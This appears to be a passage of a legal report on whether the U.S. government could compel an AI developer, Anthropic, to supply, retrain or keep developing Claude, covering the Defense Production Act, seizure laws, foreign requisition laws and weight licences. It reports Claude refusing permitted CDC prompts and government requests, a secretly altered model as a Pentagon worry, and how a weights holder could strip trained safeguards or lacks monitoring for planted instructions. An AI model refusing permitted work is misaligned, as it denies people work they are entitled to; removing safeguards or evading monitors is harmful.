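The developer's best argument from that ambiguity is the major questions doctrine. It requires officials who claim a power of vast economic or political significance to show clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop a climate rule that would have shifted power generation away from coal.

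On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers law. The law lets the President "regulate" importation, but the Court held 6–3 that this doesn't include imposing tariffs. The ruling invalidated two sets of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, according to *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026). The law firm Venable nonetheless expects the decision to shape how lower courts treat claims of executive power (*Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026).

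For a developer, the parallel is fairly close. In each case, a President relies on a short phrase in an old national security law to claim a new power. "Development" appears in the Act's definition of services, but not in the sentence that lets the President compel anyone. No president has used the Act to command research in seventy-six years.

The government could answer that tariffs are different because they raise revenue, a power the Constitution assigns to Congress, and because the 1977 law never mentions them. Title I, by contrast, expressly authorizes the President to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts, so compulsion is the purpose of the statute. The government could also argue that a retraining order is too small to be a major question. The order in the earlier example requires $5 million of computing, while the tariffs affected imports from most of the world. And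 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the major questions doctrine doesn't belong in national security cases, because Presidents need flexibility there and Congress normally means to give it.

The small size of a single order helps the government less than it seems to, since courts consider the power the government claims and not only its first use. If the Act lets the President order one developer to retrain one model, it presumably lets him order every developer to retrain every model that some defence programme could use. Still, the government would have a much better case for a retraining order than it had for the tariffs, because Title I has plain language about compulsion. A judge might well decide the case on the ordinary meaning of the text, without applying the doctrine.

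The doctrine would help a developer most against an order for continued development. The President would be claiming the power to direct a private company's research indefinitely, and nothing in Title I clearly refers to that power.

Courts wouldn't have to accept federal agencies' broad reading of the Act. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A judge might consider FEMA's view that companies must accept contracts for unfamiliar products, but wouldn't have to follow it. Courts would still defer to the President's judgement that the military needs something, as in *Eastern*.

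### What a judge could enforce

If the government won on the statute and asked for an injunction, federal rules would require the order to describe "in reasonable detail" what the company must do. A judge could hold the company in contempt only on clear and convincing evidence that it disobeyed a clear instruction. An order to "deliver a version that refuses no more than 10 of these 500 requests" would be specific enough to enforce, but an order to "keep improving the model" wouldn't. A prosecutor would have similar trouble proving that a developer's failure to improve a model was wilful.

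Courts have long avoided ordering people to perform skilled work. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English judge barred the soprano Johanna Wagner from singing at a rival theatre but said he couldn't make her sing at the one she had left. By the same logic, an American judge could more easily stop a developer from serving other customers ahead of the Pentagon than compel its researchers to make new discoveries.

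The rule isn't absolute, and it mainly protects individuals. American judges have supervised prisons and school systems for years, with court-appointed experts reporting on progress. A judge could appoint a similar expert to monitor a developer. But the expert would have as much difficulty as on-site officials in telling whether the developer was failing despite real effort or was reluctant to do the work, and would also have to prove the reluctance in court.

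### Whether retraining compels speech

If courts accepted the government's reading of the Act, the developer would turn to the First Amendment. Rozenshtein sets out the argument that if training decisions are editorial choices, making Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards forces it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to show, even though algorithms carry out the decision. A developer also decides what its product should and shouldn't express. Anthropic writes those decisions down in a document it calls a constitution and trains Claude to follow it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she opposed. On this argument, the Pentagon can't make Anthropic train Claude to help with mass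 surveillance.

Developers can also cite decisions that treat computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But programmers don't use model weights that way. And in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but allowed the government to restrict it because of what it did when run. A government lawyer would argue that weights can be regulated for the same reason, especially when the model produces lists of targets rather than essays.

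Courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs are speech either. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company might have a weaker claim if it left decisions about content to an AI system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Anthropic's own statements help it argue that training Claude is more like expression than engineering. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's September ruling on the second designation, the majority quoted Amodei's explanation that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". But the majority also cited trained restrictions as part of the reason the Pentagon could regard Claude as a risk. The more convincingly Anthropic presents Claude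 as an expression of the company's values, the easier it is for the Pentagon to say that it can't rely on Claude to follow orders.

The most damaging reply to the developer seems to come from *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools that objected to the military's policy on gay service members wanted to keep its recruiters off campus without losing federal money. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them and said Congress could even have ordered them to admit the recruiters. The law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, and nobody would think they agreed with every recruiter they hosted. A retrained Claude on a classified network would have an even smaller audience, and few of its users would take its answers as Anthropic's opinions. The developer could answer that hosting a recruiter only requires providing space, while retraining a model requires creating something,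 as in *303 Creative*.

If a court found that retraining was compelled expression, the government would probably have to show that it had no less restrictive way to meet its need. Hegseth weakened that argument at the 24 February meeting when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

The strength of a speech claim depends on what the government demands. An order to drop the usage restrictions would change a contract, which is a weak basis for the claim. An order to retrain the model to remove particular refusals is the strongest basis. An order to continue development might not compel any message, since the developer could still decide how the model should behave. The objection would then be to the forced work.

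### The two rulings on Anthropic

No court has applied these arguments to an order under the Act, but two have ruled on how the government punished Anthropic for refusing. They reached opposite results under different procurement laws.

On 27 August 2026, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway, and it failed. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The court accepted that national security calls for deference, but not for "abdication of the judicial role", quoting an earlier Supreme Court case. It also treated Hegseth's threat to use the Act as evidence against the government, because the threat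 didn't fit with a real fear of sabotage. Amodei had made a similar point.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Before the government did anything else in California, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, 2–1, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk, noting that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since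 its founding. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't reach the speech question.

The majority's approach would help the government defend a Title I order in two ways. The majority treated refusing a contract as business conduct, which makes it harder to call refusing a rated order speech. It was also reluctant to question the Pentagon's judgment, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) had reported from the May hearing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary rather than on what Congress wrote about the threats it had in mind. If judges relied on dictionary definitions to read the Act, "any effort" needed for "development" would cover a great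 deal.

But the Pentagon was trying to stop buying from Anthropic, and even the California court agreed that it could choose its suppliers. Courts that defer to the government when it stops buying from a company wouldn't necessarily defer as much when it forces a company to keep selling. The Pentagon's winning argument would also be awkward to repeat. In California it said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, but an order to retrain Claude would rely on Anthropic to make the kind of change the Pentagon claimed to fear.

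The September ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

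### Whether the threat is enough

Rozenshtein argued in February that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might change Anthropic's behaviour by itself. This is plausible, because a lawsuit is slow and distracting, customers dislike uncertainty, and *Eastern* suggests that a company that gives way to informal pressure may have some protection if the customers it lets down sue. Legal doubt about the Act can even help the government, since neither side's lawyers can promise a result.

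Anthropic refused within two days, although it also faced the designation, which it later estimated could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Nobody outside the administration knows whether doubts about the Act contributed to the government's choice to exclude the company instead of compelling it. One refusal doesn't show that such threats fail in general, and Anthropic was unusually hard to pressure. It told the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it.

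The other developers' decisions don't settle the question. Rozenshtein noted that, before the deadline passed, several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work. So the threat against Anthropic can't have persuaded them. It may have discouraged them from changing their minds, and the California court concluded that the administration wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

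If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon will have less need to mention the Act. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that US companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A designation that an appeals court has upheld is a more credible threat than a production order that no court has tested. The threat is still limited, because the government loses the supplier if it carries the threat out.

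Anthropic also gave the government a lot of help without a threat. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the refusal, it announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence. It briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company, gave government partners access and, according to its evidence in California, committed substantial resources at no cost to national security customers. Anthropic wanted to do this work, whereas Hegseth's threat had concerned two uses that it didn't want to support, and it hadn't changed its position on them.

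## Seizure and requisition laws in the United States and elsewhere

If a developer refused a Title I order and the courts wouldn't enforce it, the government could try to take over the company and run it. New managers could approve a training run that the old ones had refused, but they would still need people who know how to carry it out.

The Act has not allowed such a takeover since 1953, when Congress let its requisition title lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* describes that title as authority to requisition "materials, property, and facilities for national defense", which does not include services or people. The opening of Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) likewise mentions materials and facilities and "the requisitioning thereof". So even in 1950 the government could have requisitioned a laboratory's machines but not its scientists'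 labor.

The lapse of the Title II seizure power also weakens any attempt to use the Title I allocation power as a substitute. A President who "allocated" a whole laboratory to the Pentagon would be using Title I to do what Congress stopped authorising under Title II, and the company would argue this in court.

### The two seizure laws that remain

Two other laws still let the President seize a company's plant after it refuses a military order.

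Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. § 3816) applies when the President finds that the armed forces need prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials". An agency then orders them from a company operating a "plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce them. If the company "refuses or fails" to give the order precedence, deliver on time, produce the right kind or quality, or supply at the agreed price, the President may take immediate possession of its facilities and operate them to make the goods. The government must pay the company a fair rent. Wilful refusal is a felony carrying up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

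This wording fits a software company poorly. A court might accept that a laboratory is a "facility", although "plant" and "mine" suggest an industrial site. The data centres used for training are more clearly facilities, but the President may seize only those "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. Anthropic rents much of its computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. To seize their data centres, the government would have to place an order with those companies too, and they would have to refuse or fail to fill it.

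Section 18's phrase "articles or materials" is also narrower than the language of the Defense Production Act. The government could argue that a file of model weights is an article, but section 18 doesn't mention services, technical information or development. Because computing time is a service, section 18 probably wouldn't cover an order to run the model on reserved chips, though Title I of the Defense Production Act easily would.

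Congress must also have authorised the purchase "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" (or of the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists). The public version of Claude clearly fails this test. Even Claude Gov might fail, since intelligence agencies outside the armed forces use it, but a version retrained for the Pentagon alone could pass.

For any order above $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session, during which either house of Congress can block the order by resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a single house can't veto executive action, so a court would have to decide whether the waiting period still applies without the veto. The retraining order in the earlier example would cost too little to trigger the wait. An order for a new frontier model would cost far more than $25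 million, and 60 days is twice as long as Hegseth was willing to wait for new models.

The other law is the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section (10 U.S.C. § 4882, formerly § 2538). It has no waiting period or spending threshold, but it applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The section doesn't define war, so a company could argue that undeclared fighting, such as the 2026 war with Iran, doesn't count as war. The President may order from a company "necessary products or materials" of a type that it usually produces or could produce. If the company refuses, he may seize "any plant that is equipped to manufacture", or could readily be converted to manufacture, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces".

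"Necessary supplies" could include software, but the section repeatedly uses the word "manufacture", which few people would apply to training a model. An older section of the U.S. Code, on ships and war material, refers to taking "any factory", which describes an AI laboratory even less well.

Section 4882 allows seizure only when a company refuses an order, but section 18 also allows it when a company fails to fill one. Under section 18, a developer could accept an order for a better model, try hard, produce nothing useful and then lose its premises. The government wouldn't have to prove that the researchers had held back, which would be difficult. But if they had done their best, officials would be taking over a laboratory whose own experts hadn't been able to solve the problem.

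The wording of section 18 gives the government an arguable case for ordering a finished copy of the weights or a defined retraining job, and the wording of section 4882 gives it a weaker one. Neither law fits an open-ended programme of development, because both are written for goods that someone can describe in an order.

### Montgomery Ward

The closest precedent for applying a seizure law to an unexpected kind of business involves Montgomery Ward, then the second-largest mail-order retailer in the United States. It had more than 600 stores and about 70,000 employees, and it sold a fifth of the manufactured goods American farmers bought. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions.

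In 1942 Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board to settle labour disputes that might disrupt the war effort. Montgomery Ward repeatedly ignored the Board's rulings against it. After the company refused to extend a union contract, its workers in Chicago went on strike on 12 April 1944. On 25 April Roosevelt ordered his commerce secretary to take over the company's Chicago operations.

According to Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Avery then refused to leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out. A photograph of the removal ran on front pages across the country. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had pleaded with Roosevelt not to make soldiers work as shop clerks. A Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The government returned the business in less than two weeks, during which Avery ran most of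 its affairs by telephone.

A strike in Detroit that December led to a second seizure. On 28 December the Army took over Montgomery Ward properties in nine cities, and the government asked a federal court to declare the seizure lawful. It relied on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let the President seize any plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war, if a labour dispute had interrupted its work.

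Montgomery Ward owned three factories, but they made less than 2% of what it sold, and the seizure order didn't cover them. The government therefore had to show that storing, selling and shipping goods counted as "production".

On 27 January 1945, Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*. He wrote that production and distribution "are not synonymous terms" and that no dictionary he had consulted treated them as synonyms. Because seizure was the harshest part of the law, he thought Congress would have mentioned retailers if it had meant to include them. He also rejected the government's fallback argument that the President, as Commander in Chief, could seize the company, because its stores were nowhere near the fighting. The Army kept possession while the government appealed.

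The Seventh Circuit appeal court reversed his decision by two votes to one in June, in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). The majority reasoned that courts should read wartime laws generously. It took its definition of "production" from a different statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act, which covers goods that workers have "handled" or "in any other manner worked on". It also cited against the company its own 35,466 applications for priority access to scarce goods, in which Montgomery Ward had stated that it needed the goods for the war effort. The majority even wrote that children who collected waste paper were engaged in production.

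The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, after the war had ended. On 5 November, in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case as moot. The appeal court's ruling for the government therefore has no force as precedent, although a judge could still find its reasoning persuasive. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court based on the statute's wording.

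An AI developer would find it harder than Montgomery Ward did to deny that it produces anything. One of the dictionaries that Sullivan quoted defines "produce" as "to bring into existence", and training brings a set of weights into existence. The developer would have a better chance disputing the terms "articles" and "plant". If a judge followed the appeal court's approach, Anthropic's statements about how much the military relied on Claude would weaken its case, just as the priority applications weakened Montgomery Ward's.

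But the case is a poor guide to whether seizing an AI developer would work. The strikers wanted the terms that the Board had ordered, so the government could hope to get them back to work by taking over and imposing those terms. Roosevelt's administration seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, mainly to keep existing work going. At an AI laboratory that had refused on principle, many staff might agree with the managers the government had removed.

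### A takeover without a statute

If neither seizure law applied, a President might claim that the Constitution itself lets him take over a company in an emergency. President Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents became operating managers for the United States, and the order required existing management to carry on as before.

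In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Seizing private property to keep production going, he wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving Presidents the power to seize strike-bound plants.

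Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson wrote that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. He described a "zone of twilight" between the two, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power and the result is likely to depend on events. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had already passed laws setting out how the government could take property, and Truman hadn't followed those procedures.

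Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, believed that a President has considerable independent power in a grave emergency, but must follow a procedure where Congress has laid one down. Section 18 was one such procedure, and Truman had made no effort to use it.

A President who seized an AI developer without a statute would face much the same objection, since section 18 is still in force and covers military orders that a company refuses. The government's best reply would be that section 18 doesn't cover software. In that case, Congress has arguably said nothing about seizing AI companies, and the President is in the zone of twilight. This argument is respectable, but a company could answer that Congress dealt with the supply of the armed forces as a whole and chose which things the President may seize. The government's argument would also be awkward for an administration that had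 just claimed that the Defense Production Act covers AI.

*Youngstown* leaves some room for a seizure in a real emergency. Justice Harold Burton pointed out that the case did not involve an imminent invasion or threatened attack. If an enemy were attacking American networks and one company's model could stop the attack, a court might well tolerate a seizure lasting days. Continued development takes months or years, which gives Congress enough time to pass a law.

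### What the government would owe

Justice William Douglas gave a more practical reason for the result in *Youngstown*. The government must pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorise the taking. The compensation for taking a large AI developer would be enormous.

The leading case on temporary takeovers of a business is the Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The trial judge did not let the jury consider the loss of customers.

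The Supreme Court approved the rent but held that it wasn't enough. By running the company's only plant, the Army had also taken temporary use of its customer relationships. If a buyer would have paid something for these relationships, the government had to pay for them too. The Court capped this extra payment at the value of temporary control over them.

Suppose the government takes over a developer's offices, chips and software for a year, and the developer has to stop serving its customers. The assets would rent for $8 billion alone, or $11 billion as part of a running business. The government would owe $8 billion, plus up to $3 billion for the use of the business. If the developer could keep serving its customers from other premises, the government probably wouldn't owe the extra $3 billion, because the owners would have kept the business. If half the customers never came back, the $3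 billion cap might leave the owners with part of the loss.

The Court measured value by what a willing buyer would pay. It disregarded what the property was worth to the government, so the government might pay no more than commercial rent for a model of immense military value. The Court also disregarded an owner's "idiosyncratic attachment", so Anthropic presumably could not claim compensation for the violation of its principles.

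The government could take the company's shares instead of renting its laboratory. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation but doesn't otherwise limit what the government can seize, and that the government has seized patents and corporate stock before. In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, so the government pays $200 million for control of the company. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public, but Porcaro suggests the government might pay far less. Control through shares would solve some of the problems with the word "plant", since a new board could tell the company to drop its usage restrictions. But after *Youngstown* the President would need a statute for this as well, and neither section 18 nor section 4882 mentions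 shares.

The second Trump administration has preferred acquiring stakes in companies to seizing them. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the federal government holds equity and regards the stakes as bids for control. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that a partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. A company that sells a stake willingly is likely to keep its staff, but companies can also refuse to sell.

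### Buildings, files and people

The Army's takeover of the laundry worked well enough. Most of the 180 employees stayed, and one of the three brothers who ran the company became the operating manager. The staff already knew how to do the work, and the Army didn't ask them to invent anything.

If the government seized an AI laboratory, it would get the offices, any computers the company owned and whatever was stored on them, including the weights, the training code, the data and the records of past experiments. A competent new team could use these to run the current model and perhaps repeat an old training run. The government would not get the staff, who could still resign under the Thirteenth Amendment. Section 18 does not require them to stay, and it keeps employment laws in force at a seized plant. Even the War Labor Disputes Act, which made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized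 plant, exempted workers who merely stopped working.

The government could offer large salaries, and some researchers would accept. But employees' own shares give them a financial reason to stay, and seizing the shares cheaply would remove it.

The Supreme Court's opinion in the laundry case explains that part of a business's value comes from skilled management, which creates a momentum that a new owner can buy. Unless the new owner keeps adding energy and skill, that momentum "would gradually spend itself". The same would happen to a seized AI laboratory, but faster than to a laundry, because demand for laundry is steady while competing laboratories release better models every few months.

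Britain took over a company whose main asset was research. Power Jets had developed Frank Whittle's jet engine, and the government acquired it in 1944 for £135,500. Whittle and his engineers kept working there through the end of the war. In 1946 the government merged the company into a state research establishment that would not design and build its own engines. Whittle resigned in protest, and sixteen engineers followed. They had evidently been willing to work for the state, but not to give up the work they cared about. An AI developer's researchers might also resign if new managers told them to build something they objected to.

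### Laws in other countries

Some other governments have or had laws that apply to services and people as well as property. The table compares what five of these laws allow the state to take and when.

| Law | When it applies | Goods and property | Services | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 | During the Second World War, when the government thought it necessary or expedient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
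| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An urgent emergency that threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Yes, with or without compensation | Regulations may require a person or body to perform a function | No military service, and no ban on strikes |
| France, military programming law of 1 August 2023 | A current or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation, its people, territory or institutions, or a need to honour defence commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes, both individuals and companies |
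| EU, Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | After EU governments declare an emergency in the single market | No. The European Commission can ask companies to put certain orders first, and they may decline | No | No |
| China, National Defense Mobilization Law (2010) | After the national legislature's standing committee orders full or partial mobilisation | Yes, including facilities, equipment and sites | Research, production and maintenance of military products | Yes, for defence service, within age limits and with exemptions |

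The British law of 1940 went furthest. Parliament passed it in a single day, on 22 May, as German forces were overrunning France. It let the government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the King's disposal. A regulation that followed let the labour minister, Ernest Bevin, direct anyone in Great Britain to perform any service he thought them capable of. He could have ordered engineers to work in a laboratory and prosecuted those who refused. The power lapsed after the war.

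Its modern successor, the Civil Contingencies Act, limits the government much more tightly. Emergency regulations must be proportionate, they need Parliament's approval within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. The power to require a body to "act in performance of a function" might cover keeping a model running or fixing an urgent fault, but a month is too short for much development. No government has ever made regulations under this part of the Act.

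France rewrote its requisition rules in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The government can now, by decree of the council of ministers, requisition any individual or legal entity, and all the goods and services needed to counter a threat. The threat need only be foreseeable, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a war. This wording would cover a French developer such as Mistral, its computers, its services and, in principle, its individual researchers. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds France and Britain, bans forced labour but exempts service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. A researcher could reasonably argue that years of work on ever better models go beyond that exemption.

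The EU's law, which has applied since May 2026, resembles a very mild version of Title I. A company can decline a request without penalty, but if it accepts, it must put the order ahead of its other business or risk a fine. The Commission proposed a more compulsory law in 2022, but member states and the European Parliament weakened it. The law deals with disruption to trade within the EU and leaves national security to the member states, so it would be an odd basis for a military order.

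Of the five, only China's law explicitly mentions research and maintenance. After a mobilisation order, companies assigned to switch to military production or expand it must organise research and production to fill military orders, deliver on time and help the armed forces with maintenance. The law defines military products as equipment, materials and specialised production equipment for military purposes, so the government would have to treat a model as one of these. That seems easier than fitting a model into "articles or materials" produced in a "plant, mine, or other facility", especially because Chinese courts are unlikely to obstruct a mobilisation order.

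China's wording therefore fits the development of a military model best, because it covers research without requiring a broad reading of a word like "production". France's fits a general-purpose model better, because it doesn't depend on what counts as a military product and it extends to the people doing the work. Neither country's law provides a way to tell whether conscripted researchers are really trying. There is no public record of any government using one of these five laws, or either American seizure law, to make a company write, repair or improve software.

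## What a licence to current model weights gives the state

The Title I powers and the seizure laws are better suited to obtaining a finished copy of the weights than to obtaining almost anything else a government might want from an unwilling AI developer. An official can name the model in an order, and a technician can check that the files have arrived and that they run. A government that doubted its power to compel continued development might therefore settle for a licence to the current model. The value of that licence depends heavily on whether the government also holds a copy.

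### A right to use the model and a copy of it

Suppose the Pentagon has a permanent, irrevocable licence to a model that runs only on the developer's servers. If the developer switches those servers off, the licence is still valid and the Pentagon can sue, but its analysts can't use the model. If the Pentagon instead has the model on its own network and the licence expires, the model will keep working. The Pentagon may be using it unlawfully, but the developer would have to find that out and then go to court.

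Something like the second case happened at the US Air Force. A sergeant wrote a program for handling staffing data in his own time and gave colleagues copies that were set to stop working on a certain date. He refused to hand over the source code and transferred his rights to a company called Blueport, which offered the Air Force a licence. The Air Force declined, hired another contractor to recreate the program, and had that contractor alter the old copies to keep working past their expiry date. In *Blueport v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit because Congress hadn't waived the government's immunity from claims of this kind. The Air Force could use the old copies until the replacement was ready, but it still had to pay someone to build that replacement. Building a successor to a leading AI model would be a much bigger job.

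A developer can supply a model in roughly four ways, which differ in who can do what once the relationship goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who can switch it off | Who can change its behaviour | Who can inspect it | Who can repair it | Who can build a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the developer's interface | The developer, at any moment | The developer. The government can only give the model instructions. | The government can test the answers. Only the developer can examine the weights. | The developer | The developer |
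| A copy on government cloud, run with the developer's help | The government, the cloud provider or the main contractor | The developer, but only by supplying a new version that the government accepts | The government can test it privately and for as long as it likes. It may have no right to open the weights. | The cloud provider for hosting faults, the developer for faults in the weights | The developer |
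| Delivery of the weights and serving software | The government | The government | The government, including the weights but not the training data | The government for software faults, and for some faults in the weights if it has specialists | The developer. The government can make variants of the model it has. |
| Delivery of everything, including training code and data | The government | The government | The government, including how the developer trained it | The government, if it can hire people who understand the code | The government in principle, with enough chips and researchers |

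Civilian agencies mostly use something like the first arrangement. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, agreed a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase. The discount applies to usage, so agencies pay for the amount of text the model processes and do not acquire a copy of the model.

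The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude is close to the second. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to one of its main contractors and doesn't operate it afterwards. On that evidence, Anthropic can't switch the model off, but a cloud provider that hosts the copy could stop serving it, and so could a contractor whose software connects it to military data. These firms are less likely to refuse because they have much larger defence businesses to protect than Anthropic has, but the government would still rely on a private company.

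A Title I order for access over the interface would oblige the developer to cooperate every day until the order ends, whereas an order for the weights would be complete on delivery. A government facing a hostile supplier should therefore prefer the weights. But a developer that has never let a customer hold its weights could argue that it doesn't supply that item, which is a ground for rejecting a rated order. Anthropic would find this argument somewhat harder to make, because it already provides models for others to host. It could still distinguish a copy inside a cloud provider's locked system from a file that the Pentagon may open and change.

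### What weights alone lack

Model weights are unusable until software loads them onto chips. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. For the model to run at a useful speed, the whole file has to fit in the chips' memory, so the government needs at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each. It also needs memory for the documents users are working on, so this example assumes a server with eight chips. If each server can handle 100 requests at once and the department makes 5,000 at once during busy hours, it needs 50 servers, or 400 chips. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed in earlier examples, running them costs about $17.5 million a year.

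The Pentagon can afford this. But the estimate of 100 requests per server assumes good serving software, which divides the model among chips and processes many users' requests at once. A developer writes much of this software for its own models and rarely publishes it. Government engineers could adapt open-source software instead, but they would probably get fewer answers from each chip, at least at first.

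The model also needs access to the files and databases people want it to work on. Much of what users think of as Claude, such as its ability to carry out a long task by itself, depends on tools outside the model that run searches, execute code and keep track of progress. Somebody has to supply these tools and fix them when the systems they connect to change.

Monitoring doesn't come with the weights either. The commercial version of Claude runs behind safeguards that check for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the line for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. A military operator would therefore have to build its own system to detect misuse by an officer or misleading instructions that an adversary had planted in a document.

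The Pentagon is better equipped for evaluations. It and the cloud providers test new Claude models with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the results with earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise this work. The government can use these tests to check whether a model does a job well, but developers have much larger collections of tests, built up over several generations of models, for tracing why a model fails.

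Staff who know the system are the hardest thing to replace. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to make the model usable for the agency's work. An agency with only a copy of the weights would have had to find the cause of the refusals itself.

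Anyone who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour by training it further. A government with the weights therefore wouldn't need to compel the developer to meet the third of the four demands, a retrained model. Its own staff or a willing contractor could remove the trained safeguards, and the developer's objections about compelled speech and forced work would mostly no longer apply. The government would bear the risk that retraining damaged something else in the model, and it would have to find the damage without the developer's help.

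### What ordinary defence contracts allow

US defence buying rules have long required officials to acquire commercial software under the licence the seller offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet users' needs. The seller doesn't have to give up further rights or hand over unpublished technical information unless it agrees to. A developer's usage restrictions therefore apply to the military unless it negotiates their removal. A licence to use a model ordinarily includes no right to modify it or see how the developer made it.

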